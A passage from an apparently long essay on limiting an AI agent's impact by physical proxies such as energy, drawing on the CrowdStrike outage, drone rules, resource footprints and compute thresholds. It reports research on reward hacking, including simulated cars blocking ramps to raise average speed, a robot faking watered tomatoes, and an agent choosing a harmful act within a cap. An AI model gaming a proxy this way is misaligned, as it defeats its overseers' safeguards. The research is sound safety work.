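In *Causation and Misconnections*, Dowe (2004) addresses the opposite objection, that a physical connection can exist where there seems to be no causation. He argues that the theory gives a sufficient condition for causation and that intuitions can be overruled. A sufficient condition leaves room for causes that involve no transfer. In *Physics' Contribution to Causation*, Kistler (2021) defends a role for conserved quantities against a more radical view, common among philosophers of physics, that causation has no place in modern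 physics.

These replies may save the theory, but they don't help someone designing a limit. The designer wants to count the death whether the finger caused it or merely allowed it, but the meter will not record it.

A null-action baseline counts the shot, because without the trigger pull there would have been none. But it misses the canal robots, which the fuel meters catch. A designer could use both measures and assign the agent the larger figure, but some harms would still be missed. Suppose two agents are each ready to send the order that launches a missile, and each would send it if the other did not. Neither agent makes any difference compared with doing nothing, and neither uses more than about a thousand joules, so even the larger figure is small.

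### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks on companies' computers, and it regularly updates that software with small files that specify what to look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024. The file contained configuration data and no program code. The software was written to handle 20 input fields, but the update supplied 21, so the software read past the end of its allotted memory and Windows crashed.

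CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Many of those devices ran critical services. *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, estimates the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft. The average loss ranges from $6 million for a manufacturer to $143 million for an airline. About a quarter of the Fortune 500 had a service disruption, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024).

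Hospitals lost services too. Tully, Rao and colleagues had been scanning hospitals' internet services for ransomware attacks, so they had measurements from before, during and after the outage. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 dealt directly with patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. Most services whose recovery could be timed were back within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours. The internet scans could not show whether any patient came to harm.

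Sending the file took very little energy. If it was 40 kilobytes, the 8.5 million copies came to 340 gigabytes. At an assumed 0.05 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, delivering them used 17 kilowatt-hours, or 61 megajoules, about as much as a petrol car uses in 17 kilometres.

The company's earlier updates provide something close to a controlled experiment. It had sent four of the same kind in March and April, which presumably took about as much energy to deliver as the one in July, and all of them worked as expected. The harm also depended on which computers received the update. Mac and Linux computers were unaffected, as were Windows computers that stayed offline during the 78 minutes.

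The outage probably lowered the world's energy use for a day or so. Tully and colleagues mention thousands of cancelled flights. If airlines cancelled 5,000 flights, each of which would have burned 5 tonnes of fuel, they saved about 1.1 million gigajoules, roughly 18 million times the energy used to send the file. The outage would therefore count as a large benefit under a measure that subtracted energy savings.

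### The false tweet of April 2013

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over a Twitter account belonging to the Associated Press (AP), a news agency. At 1:07 p.m. New York time, they posted "Breaking: Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured" (KQED, 2013).

The Dow Jones share index fell about 143 points (1%), from 14,697 to 14,554, and then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). KQED cites a Reuters estimate that the drop briefly removed $136.5 billion from the value of the companies in the S&P 500. The AP and the White House soon denied the story. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* (2016), prosecutors alleged that a member of the Syrian Electronic Army, which supported the Syrian government, had broken into the AP's Twitter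 account and posted the tweet.

Prices recovered, so the $136.5 billion does not measure lasting harm, although investors who sold during the fall lost money to those who bought from them. But the event does show how fast a short text can affect a market when computers are among its readers. *With one false tweet, Hack Crash led to real panic* (Gambini, 2015) reports that most of the fall happened within seconds, and quotes the media scholar Tero Karppi on the unpredictable results of computers that read Twitter and act faster than people can respond.

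The false tweet from the AP's account had about 70 characters. The same words from an unknown account would have used the same energy and probably moved no prices, since traders were reacting to the AP's reputation. The message denying the story took about as little energy as the lie, so an energy cap low enough to block the lie would have blocked the correction too.

In the CrowdStrike outage, undoing the damage took much more work. Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it, but people had to repair many of the crashed ones by hand.

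### Counting the energy released downstream

The obvious repair is to charge the agent for everything its act sets off, not just for the energy it supplies. The downstream energy is

E_down = ∫ (P_act − P_null) dt

P_act is the total power that people, machines and natural processes release within the accounting boundary if the agent acts, and P_null is the total if it does nothing. E_down includes the 1,600 joules from the powder in the pistol example and the 420 trillion joules from the warhead in the missile example.

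This works for harms that release energy, such as fires, floods, explosions and most wars, provided that the agent can predict them and estimate even small probabilities accurately. In the match example, suppose the cap on expected energy is 260 gigajoules, a month's use for the 100-kilowatt laboratory. The forest fire releases 360,000 gigajoules, so the cap rules out any plan with more than about a 1 in 1,400 chance of starting it. If the true chance is 1 in 100 but the agent estimates it at 1 in 2,000, the plan is allowed.

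To predict the harm it could do, an agent would have to know how dry the forest is, or how nervous the general reading its message will be. Maxwell's argument suggests that small errors matter most in such cases. Past experience can also mislead. Before the July update, CrowdStrike had released four files of that type without a failure, and its automatic check passed the faulty one because the check contained an error.

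Other harms barely change total energy use. When a thief transfers a million dollars, the bank's computers use the same power as for an honest payment, and the thief may spend the money on much the same things as the victim would have. Counting the votes in a rigged election takes no more electricity than in a fair one. If an agent leaks the names of a government's informants, the readers' screens use a few joules. Any of these could later lead to violence, which would release energy, but the theft, the fraud and the betrayal are harmful even without it.

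A rigged election may change a country's policies and therefore its energy use for years, but the change could go in either direction. If harm were measured by energy use, a dishonest winner who closes steelworks would count as less harmful than an honest one who builds them.

Harms that reduce energy use are a bigger problem for the measure, because they can earn the agent credit. If an agent blacks out a city that normally draws 1 gigawatt, a full day without power saves 86,400 gigajoules. Under a signed measure, that saving could offset 27 years of running the laboratory. A person who dies ten years early would use about 750 gigajoules less, by the same averages as for the cured cancer patient.

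Taking the absolute value of E_down would count the blackout as an impact of 86,400 gigajoules. An agent that insulated enough houses to save that much energy would get the same score. A designer who wanted to allow the insulation would have to set the cap above 86,400 gigajoules, which would also allow the blackout.

Real events often combine these harms. A war releases energy by burning cities, but it also reduces energy use by killing people and shutting down factories. In the CrowdStrike outage, the cancelled flights saved fuel, and a hospital that could not open its patients' scans probably used about as much electricity as usual. When these effects are added into a single total in joules, some of them cancel out.

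### Valuing a signal by what scrambling it would do

Counting joules misses the content of a signal, so a designer might look for a physical measure that includes it. Shannon's theory of information is not enough, because it measures how much one thing reveals about another but not whether that matters to anyone. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to add the missing part by defining semantic information as the information a physical system has about its environment that it needs to keep existing.

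Their test is to scramble the information and see what happens to the system. They divide the world into a system, such as a bird, and its environment, such as a forest. At the start, the bird's memory matches the places where it has hidden food. They imagine moving the birds at random between forests, so that the memories and the forests are each as common as before but no longer match. After a chosen time τ, they compare the two cases:

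ΔV = V(p) − V(p̂)

Here p gives the probabilities of the system's possible states at time τ in the actual case, and p̂ gives them in the scrambled case. V is the viability function, which measures how well the system continues to exist. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative Shannon entropy, V(p) = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where x runs over those states. A living body must stay within a tiny fraction of all the possible arrangements of its atoms, so its entropy must stay low.

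To illustrate the formula, suppose the food is in one of two places and the bird remembers which, so it has one bit of information. If it gets the food, it is certain to survive, in a single "alive" state, and if it doesn't, it dies and ends up in one of eight equally likely "dead" states.

1. In the actual case the bird always survives, so V(p) = 1 × log₂ 1 = 0.
2. In the scrambled case it finds the food half the time. The probability is 1/2 for the alive state and 1/16 for each dead state.
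3. V(p̂) is therefore (1/2 × −1) + (8 × 1/16 × −4) = −2.5.
4. The value of the information is ΔV = 0 − (−2.5) = 2.5 bits.

If the bird also knew 1,000 useless bits about the forest, ΔV would still be 2.5, because scrambling those bits would not affect its survival. Rocks and hurricanes have a ΔV close to zero, since a rock lasts about as long in one field as in another and a hurricane will keep going over any similarly warm sea. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would have a negative ΔV.

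Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare this value with the minimum energy needed to acquire the information. In their example, a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and a hungry system has time to visit only one. Learning which place takes at least Landauer's limit for one bit, about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that bit, the system misses the hamburger half the time and loses an average of 500,000 joules, about 1.7 × 10²⁶ times that minimum. They note that there is no upper limit to the benefit a given amount of information can bring. This is close to Maxwell's point about work and release, but it also measures the information in bits.

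ΔV was not designed as an impact measure and would need changing before it could serve as one. Scrambling breaks the match between a system and its surroundings but doesn't change how often each message is sent. Suppose a company issues one of five equally likely updates, and one of the five crashes any computer that installs it. If each computer instead receives an update at random, a fifth of them still crash on average, so ΔV is zero even though the faulty update is harmful. An agent certain to send one particular harmful message would also score zero, because there would be nothing to scramble.

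A designer could keep the viability function and compare the agent's message with silence:

L = V(p_null) − V(p_act)

L is the viability that the receiver loses because the agent sent the message. For a message that disables a patient's heart monitor, L could be large even though sending the message takes less than a joule. But calculating L again requires the null-action baseline, which depends on the agent's predictions.

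The designer also has to decide whose viability counts. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition applies to any physical system, and they consider choosing the system and timescale "objectively", by finding those with the highest semantic information. Such a search could select bacteria as readily as their human hosts, and an antibiotic would then be measured as having a large harmful impact. If the designer chooses people, the measure is no longer value-neutral.

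A message's effect on survival also depends on the timescale over which it is measured. For human beings, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest timescales from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. A lie about a vaccine might have no effect on survival within a week but a large effect within a decade.

Negative entropy also isn't quite the same as survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human being and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so the function might not change if one replaced the other. They suggest an alternative, the probability that the system stays within the set of states in which it can maintain itself. But someone has to specify that set, which they call an incredibly challenging problem even for the bacterium *E. coli*. In practice, a designer would probably use something cruder, such as a doctor's definition of being alive.

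Even with a perfect measure of survival, L would miss many of the harms that leave energy use unchanged. Most people survive the theft of their savings or a rigged election. To include those losses, the designer would have to add money, votes and privacy to the viability function and decide how much each is worth.

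## Checking whether physical quantities track harm

Theft and election fraud can leave energy use unchanged, so no limit on physical quantities will prevent every harm. Such a limit could still help if harm usually rises with the energy used or the matter moved. Researchers who design impact measures disagree about whether to expect this. In injury prevention, environmental accounting and AI law, people already use physical quantities to predict or limit harm, and some have checked how well this works.

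### Turner's and Krakovna's objections

Alex Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that designers went wrong by asking how much two states of the world differ. He calls physical difference "necessary, but not sufficient" for an event to matter to someone, since many physical differences matter to nobody.

Turner also gives readers three minutes to find cases where their intuition disagrees with a proposed rule that impact is closely related to changes in the identities of objects. Turner's own list includes losing your keys, failing a critical test, having your heart broken, and taking a pill that makes you think murder is acceptable. Few objects change in these cases, but the person can no longer get, or no longer wants, much of what they wanted before. In Turner's theory, an event has a large impact on people when it changes how well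 they can achieve their goals.

A cap on physical change needs a stronger connection between physical change and harm than the one Turner accepts. It prevents a harm only if that harm needs more physical change than the cap allows. Some harms need very little. For example, losing a set of keys can mean moving 50 grams of metal by a metre.

Victoria Krakovna's main concern is large physical changes that don't matter. In the real world, a value-neutral measure would probably consist mostly of heat, air currents and the positions of air molecules. For example, a seated person's body heat might lift 30 litres of air per second, or about 130 kilograms in an hour. If that air rises 2 metres, it counts as 260 kilogram-metres, five times as much as carrying a 10-kilogram bucket across a room. Penalizing such a measure would discourage harmless acts along with harmful ones, so designers would lose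 a lot of useful work while gaining only a little safety.

One reply is that an agent with coarser perception would ignore most of this. If it can't detect individual air molecules, all their arrangements look the same to it, as they do to people. But Krakovna pointed out that some things that matter are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. Still, Krakovna thinks a measure can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to design than a full account of them.

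A commenter on Turner's post went further and argued that any useful agent would already have a suitable model of the world. The model would give no weight to the air the agent displaces, but it would give a lot of weight to people if they were important enough to the agent's plans that it might need to kill them. Designers could then measure impact by comparing states in the agent's own model, without extra work. But an agent's model contains what affects its goal. An agent that runs a factory needs to know how fast the river flows past the cooling pipes, but it can do its job without knowing that there are fish in the water.

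Another commenter objected that Turner's kind of impact is hard to calculate because the agent would need a detailed understanding of what people want and how they divide the world into things. Without that understanding, the commenter argued, the agent would either do nothing or make many mistakes, while comparing states seems easier. Someone else replied that mistakes about human values may be less dangerous in an impact measure than in an agent's goal, so a rough understanding might be enough. Turner added that the theory explains why people find events important but can't yet be used to decide what to build.

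The best argument for a physical proxy is probably that it is easy to calculate, since reading a meter requires no theory of what people want. But in the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, a penalty on the mass of waste can favour a poisonous reaction over a harmless one. A designer could multiply each tonne by its toxicity, but someone would then have to judge which wastes are harmful.

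Lindner and colleagues add that a penalty on impact also discourages unplanned benefits. If the agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, the penalty would be a reason not to use it.

### Injury as a transfer of energy

Physical proxies have been most successful in injury prevention. In 1961 the psychologist James J. Gibson argued that a living body can be injured only through an exchange of energy, which may be mechanical, thermal, electrical, chemical or carried by radiation. William Haddon, a physician who became the first head of the US federal road-safety agency, extended the idea to injuries in which something interferes with the body's normal energy exchange, such as drowning and frostbite.

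Haddon's *On the Escape of Tigers* (1970) lists ten ways to reduce such damage. For example, people can avoid creating the dangerous energy, create less of it, release it more slowly, put a barrier in its way, or make the body better able to withstand it. Several of these methods leave the total energy unchanged. A 75-kilogram driver travelling at 50 kilometres per hour has about 7,200 joules of kinetic energy (the energy of motion). Stopping the driver within 5 centimetres against a steering wheel takes an average force of about 145,000 newtons. If a seat belt and a crumpling bonnet increase the stopping distance to 50 centimetres, the average force is a tenth of that, although the driver loses the same energy.

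Regulators have applied this approach to drones. A 2019 EU regulation requires light drones in class C1 either to weigh less than 900 grams or to transmit less than 80 joules to a person's head on impact at terminal velocity. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on flights over people, which took effect in 2021, sets limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds (15 and 34 joules) for two categories of drone. A drone's impact must cause less severe injury than a rigid object transferring that much energy would. A drone that bends or breaks apart can therefore carry more kinetic energy than the limit and still pass.

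Both sets of rules combine energy limits with other conditions. The American rule also forbids exposed rotor blades that would cut skin, because a cut takes little energy. In the EU, people must register as operators if their drone weighs 250 grams or more or could transfer more than 80 joules to a person. Because an energy limit doesn't protect privacy, they must also register if the drone carries a camera or another sensor that can capture personal data, unless it is a toy.

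Collaborative robots, which work next to people without a safety cage, have much lower limits. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) gives maximum forces and pressures for 29 areas of the body, based on tests of when volunteers began to feel pain. A robot may press on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, or strike it briefly with 280. If the chest behaves like a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 newtons per metre, the energy of the brief contact is

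E = F²/2k = 280² / 50,000 ≈ 1.6 joules

That is about a fiftieth of the European drone limit, mainly because the specification is meant to prevent pain, while the drone rule is meant to prevent serious injury. Pressure needs its own limit because the same force does more damage through a narrower tip.

These limits are useful because the energy, or the force that delivers it, breaks the bone, but they apply only to injuries from contact. In December 2018, Gatwick Airport stopped flights for about 30 hours after people reported drones near the runway. About 1,000 flights were cancelled or diverted, affecting about 140,000 passengers, but no drone hit anyone. The police closed their investigation nine months later without identifying an operator. Some people doubt that there was a drone at all, in which case the reports alone caused the disruption.

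Even if there was a drone, the danger came from the aircraft's motion rather than the drone's own kinetic energy. A 1-kilogram drone hovering in front of an airliner has almost none. If the airliner hits it at 70 metres per second, the collision involves about 2,450 joules, 30 times the European limit, and the aircraft supplies nearly all of it. The British government responded in 2019 by extending the no-fly zone for drones around airports from 1 kilometre to 5. That rule applies to a drone based on where it is, whatever its speed.

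### Resource use and environmental damage

In *Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage*, Steinmann, Schipper and colleagues (2017) compared four simple quantities with estimates of environmental damage for 976 products, including crops, chemicals, metals and plastics. The quantities were the fossil energy, raw materials, land and fresh water needed to make a kilogram of each product and bring it to market. The researchers estimated the damage from about 1,600 types of emission and from the use of resources. They measured harm to human health in years of life lost or lived with disability, and harm to biodiversity in local losses of species.

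The researchers fitted a formula that predicts the logarithm of the damage from the logarithms of the four quantities. It accounted for more than 90% of the variation in health damage and at least 90% of the variation in biodiversity damage. Fossil energy was the best predictor of health damage because burning fuel releases carbon dioxide, fine particles and sulphur dioxide, which cause most of the estimated harm.

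The formula did less well where the harm came from something else, accounting for 70% to 80% of the variation in health damage from plastics and building materials. Making some plastics releases gases that damage the ozone layer and warm the climate, and the amount released depends little on how much energy or material the factory uses. The chemical plant is an extreme case of the same problem.

Heijungs (2017), in *Comment on “Resource Footprints are Good Proxies of Environmental Damage”*, used the same data to argue that the formula is a poor guide to decisions. The formula's predictions of health damage ranged from 0.03 to 28 times the detailed estimates. It also often reversed the ranking of two products, so a buyer who relied on it could choose the more harmful one.

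Both results can be right because the products differ so much. A kilogram of water causes about 2 × 10⁻⁹ years of health damage, and a kilogram of rhodium causes 30 million times as much. Suppose the typical spread among products is a factor of 32, or 1.5 powers of ten. A formula that accounts for 90% of the variation leaves an error of 1.5 × √0.1 ≈ 0.47 powers of ten, or a factor of 3. That error is small compared with the difference between water and rhodium, but large for someone comparing two kinds of plastic.

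To remove differences in scale, Heijungs calculated the health damage for the amount of each product that takes one megajoule to make. The average was 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ years, with a standard deviation more than three times as large. Harm therefore varies widely among products with the same energy use, and energy use can't be used to predict which of them do more harm.

For an AI agent, these results are more encouraging for a cap than for a penalty. A cap has to separate tasks from disasters that may be millions of times larger, while a penalty often has to distinguish between plans of similar size. But the damage figures are estimates calculated from the same database as the resource figures. They cover routine manufacturing and don't include harm from events such as a forged order or a faulty software update.

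Mass alone is a worse proxy than the four quantities together. *Dematerialization* (van der Voet, van Oers and Nikolic, 2004), a study for Dutch policymakers, found that the environmental impact per kilogram of different materials varies by many orders of magnitude. Materials used in bulk generally do less harm per kilogram than those used in small quantities. Total harm therefore varies much less between materials than mass does, and heavy metals can be a priority even though the Netherlands uses little of them. CE Delft's *Indicatoren en dematerialisatiebeleid* (2004) reports that the European Commission decided to base its policy for reducing material use mainly on environmental impact and no longer on kilograms.

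The choice of measure can also change where the harm appears to fall. *Resource footprints and their ecosystem consequences* (Verones, Moran and colleagues, 2017) compared countries by the resources behind their consumption and by the resulting damage to ecosystems. Much of the burden from wealthy countries' consumption falls on poorer countries when it is measured by resources, but it often falls on wealthy countries when it is measured by damage.

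### Training compute in AI law

Some laws on AI use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations computers perform to train a model, which is closely related to energy use. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At an assumed 400 billion operations per joule, that many operations would take about 25,000 gigajoules, enough to power the 100-kilowatt laboratory for about eight years.

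The EU threshold is in force, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A 2023 US executive order required developers to report on models above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California adopted the same figure in a law later that year. Britain has no binding threshold.

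A model that exceeds the EU threshold is still legal, but its developer has extra duties and officials can examine the model more closely. A proxy used this way needn't be as accurate as a cap that has to prevent disasters by itself. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and it says the model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

The main criticism is that the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would fit under the EU threshold after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one.

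A developer can also make a model more capable after training, by having it reason for longer or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model uses more compute on each answer. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary approach set no obligations for the compute a model uses while it is working, but still considers thresholds useful for a preliminary check.

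Others complain that the threshold covers too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to show that their model does not pose the presumed risk.

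Regulators keep using compute partly because they can measure it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) says that training compute is reliable to measure but may be a poor proxy for risk, while statistics on how people use a model could show the risk well but may be hard to collect. A designer faces a similar choice between metering an agent's electricity use and forecasting all the effects of its actions.

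### When a physical proxy works

A physical quantity predicts harm best when it is part of one known mechanism. A falling drone injures someone by transferring energy to their head, so halving the energy makes the injury less severe. Fossil energy predicts health damage because burning the fuel releases harmful pollution. An AI agent can cause harm in many ways, and some, such as leaking a list of informants, do not depend on a particular amount of energy.

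For a physical quantity to keep tracking harm, the cases it is applied to also have to stay similar. A regulator can set a limit for collaborative robots because workers' bodies will be much the same next year. Training compute is a less stable guide because the programs that use it improve every year. Steinmann and colleagues' formula might also fail for a factory that runs on solar power, because the health damage from using energy depends on its source.

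Even a reliable proxy can fail once someone has a reason to game it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law. Proxies based on physical measurements can fail in this way too. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and clean their exhaust fully only during the test. The laboratory instruments were accurate, but on the road some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

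An agent can undermine a proxy without meaning to cheat. Suppose a designer studies 10,000 ordinary acts and finds the following.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| High energy | 900 | 100 |
| Low energy | 8,991 | 9 |

High-energy acts are harmful 10% of the time and low-energy acts 0.1% of the time. The correlation between energy and harm is about 0.29. If a cap ruled out high-energy acts and people otherwise kept acting as before, the share of harmful acts would fall from 1.09% to 0.1%, which would make the cap look very effective.

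Now an agent searches the 9,000 low-energy acts for the one that earns the most reward. If that act is one of the nine harmful ones, for example because forging an order earns more than sending an honest report, the agent picks it every time. The share of its acts that are harmful rises to 100%, even though the agent obeys the cap and the designer's figures were correct.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define this problem mathematically in *Correlated Proxies*. They start with a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving, such as how typical people drive. A proxy reward is r-correlated if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

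In one of their examples, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true goal is to reduce everyone's total travel time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher average speed comes with shorter travel time. But when the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while people on the ramps waited indefinitely.

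Laidlaw and colleagues also show how far an agent can depart from the base policy before the proxy stops being useful. Their argument has five steps.

1. Rescale the proxy reward and the true reward so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Call them P and T.
2. Since their correlation is r, P = rT + √(1 − r²) Z. Here Z is the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with the true reward, and it also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
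3. Under a new policy, the averages are related in the same way: P̄ = rT̄ + √(1 − r²) Z̄.
4. Z̄ can't exceed √χ². The quantity χ² (chi-squared) measures how much more often the new policy leads to certain situations and actions than the base policy does.
5. Therefore T̄ ≥ (P̄ − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

If the right side is above zero, the new policy is better than the base policy under the true reward, even though nobody has measured that reward.

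To apply this to an energy cap on the 10,000 acts, let the true reward be −1 for a harmful act and 0 for a harmless one, and let the proxy reward be 1 for a low-energy act and 0 for a high-energy one. If people choose among the low-energy acts at random, χ² is 0.11 and P̄ is 0.33. The formula guarantees an improvement of about 0.05 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 0.10. If the agent always performs one particular act, χ² is 9,999. P̄ is still 0.33, but the guarantee falls to about −330, which is too low to limit harm at all.

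The formula also requires the new policy to avoid anything that never happens under the base policy. An agent that copies a strawberry cell by cell would break this condition, because nobody has ever done that.

The researchers tested a penalty based on χ² in four realistic settings and a simple grid world. They simulated traffic, a pandemic in which the agent sets lockdown rules, and patients with diabetes to whom the agent gives insulin. In the fourth setting, they trained a chatbot on a learned model of human preferences. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table shows the true reward, where higher is better.

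| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave worse results than the base policy in all five settings, and adding the penalty gave better ones. But the table uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward in each setting. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the weight some other way. The theory supplies a formula, but the designer would have to estimate r to use it.

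The penalty worked best when it covered the situations an agent reached as well as its individual actions. An insulin policy could give nearly the usual dose at each step and still leave patients with blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, an agent that adds only 100 kilowatts each minute can be using 144 megawatts after a day.

Laidlaw and colleagues also explain why nobody should expect a perfect proxy. Earlier researchers found that a proxy an agent can never exploit has to be the true reward multiplied by a constant. An energy measure could meet that standard only if harm were always proportional to energy.

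Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, argue that Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier method gives a weak guarantee in the worst case. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst possible true reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy. Across five settings, their agents had better worst-case results than those trained with the earlier method. But where the base policy provides no data, the worst possible reward has no lower limit.

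A penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour also restricts what an agent can learn. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a way to loosen this restriction for language models. Training favours policies whose reward would hardly change if the policy changed slightly, because the proxy tends to be more accurate for those policies. The model can then move further from its starting point.

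*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) has the agent check each surprising experience before learning from it. The agent predicts how it would behave after training with and without that experience, and scores both results by its current estimate of what is valuable. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In one test, an agent had to push a box upwards, but a faulty tile gave it 5 points each time it stepped there. Stepping on the tile also moved the box down. An ordinary agent kept returning to the tile, while the agent with the check kept pushing the box up. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robots, the method did about as well as training on the true reward.

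Opryshko and colleagues based the agent's estimate of what is valuable on early experiences that contained no reward hacking. For the robots, random movements were enough, because they rarely triggered the fault. In the grid worlds, an agent would soon stumble on the fault, so the researchers built a copy of each world without it. To do this, they had to know what the fault was.

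## Improving the measure or adding other limits

An agent that searches thousands of low-energy acts for the most rewarding one may find a harmful act that stays within the energy cap. Designers can respond by measuring something closer to harm, such as whether a change is permanent. They can also keep the energy cap and add other limits.

### Penalising changes that can't be undone

A one-kilogram vase that falls a metre onto a stone floor releases about 10 joules. Boiling a litre of water uses about 37,000 times as much energy and produces about 37,000 times as much entropy, but people can refill the kettle, whereas they can't unbreak the vase.

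Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, trained a program to recognise changes like the broken vase by watching what usually happens. Their function h gives each state of the world a number. Training adjusts h so that the number tends to rise as time passes, by maximising

E[h(s′) − h(s)] − c E[(h(s′) − h(s))²]

Here s is a state, s′ is the state one step later, E is the average over all recorded steps, and c is a positive constant. The first term is larger when h rises. The second term, which contains c, stops h from growing without limit.

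Suppose the recordings show only two states, A and B. A fraction p of the steps go from A to B and the rest go back. If Δ is h(B) − h(A), the expression becomes (2p − 1)Δ − cΔ², which is largest when

Δ = (2p − 1) / 2c

If the steps go in both directions equally often, p is 1/2 and Δ is zero. If no step goes back from B to A, p is 1 and Δ has its largest value, 1/2c. So h stays level when changes go back and forth equally often, and rises when they go in only one direction.

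The designer then penalises the agent for raising h:

R − λ max(h(s′) − h(s), 0)

Because a fall in h earns nothing, the agent can't offset one irreversible change with another.

To test the idea, Rahaman and colleagues used a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with a 50% chance of holding a vase. An agent that enters a cell breaks any vase in it. They recorded 4,096 runs of 128 random moves and trained h on them, using a different method to stop it from growing. After training, h rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke and stayed level when the agent moved without breaking one. The program had in effect learned to count broken vases without being given a definition of a vase.

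They then trained an agent to reach a goal within 30 moves. It earned 1 point for each move towards the goal, lost 1 for each move away, and lost 10 if it ran out of time. With an added penalty of 4 points for each large jump in h, the agent broke fewer vases but reached the goal less often. Part of that drop was probably unavoidable, because the researchers had not ensured that a path without vases existed.

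This measure addresses Krakovna's concern about heat and air currents, since air that drifts back and forth barely changes h. But h can also rise merely because time passes. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the grid, h rose at every step, whatever the agent did. The measure also depends on whose behaviour is recorded. In recordings of someone who repairs pottery, broken vases come before whole ones, so h would rise when a vase is mended. The researchers avoided this problem by recording random moves, but in a complicated world random moves rarely reach the situations that matter, and they would be unsafe for a robot in a hospital.

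The method also needs a world with some one-way processes. In a simulation of a car in a valley, h was informative with friction and nearly constant without it.

### Learning from the order of events

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a program on an easier question: which of two moments from the same run, shown in shuffled order, came first? The change between the moments is probably irreversible if the program always answers correctly, and probably reversible if it does no better than chance. The program can learn while the agent learns its task, so it doesn't rely on random moves alone.

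They proved that this estimate has a useful connection to reversibility. Let φ be the probability that the agent, behaving as usual, will return to its earlier state after an action. Let φ̄ be the probability that the earlier state comes second when the program compares it with the state after the action. Then

φ̄ ≥ φ/2

If φ̄ is below 0.2, the agent has less than a 40% chance of returning. This doesn't prove that the action is irreversible, because the agent might be able to undo it by behaving differently.

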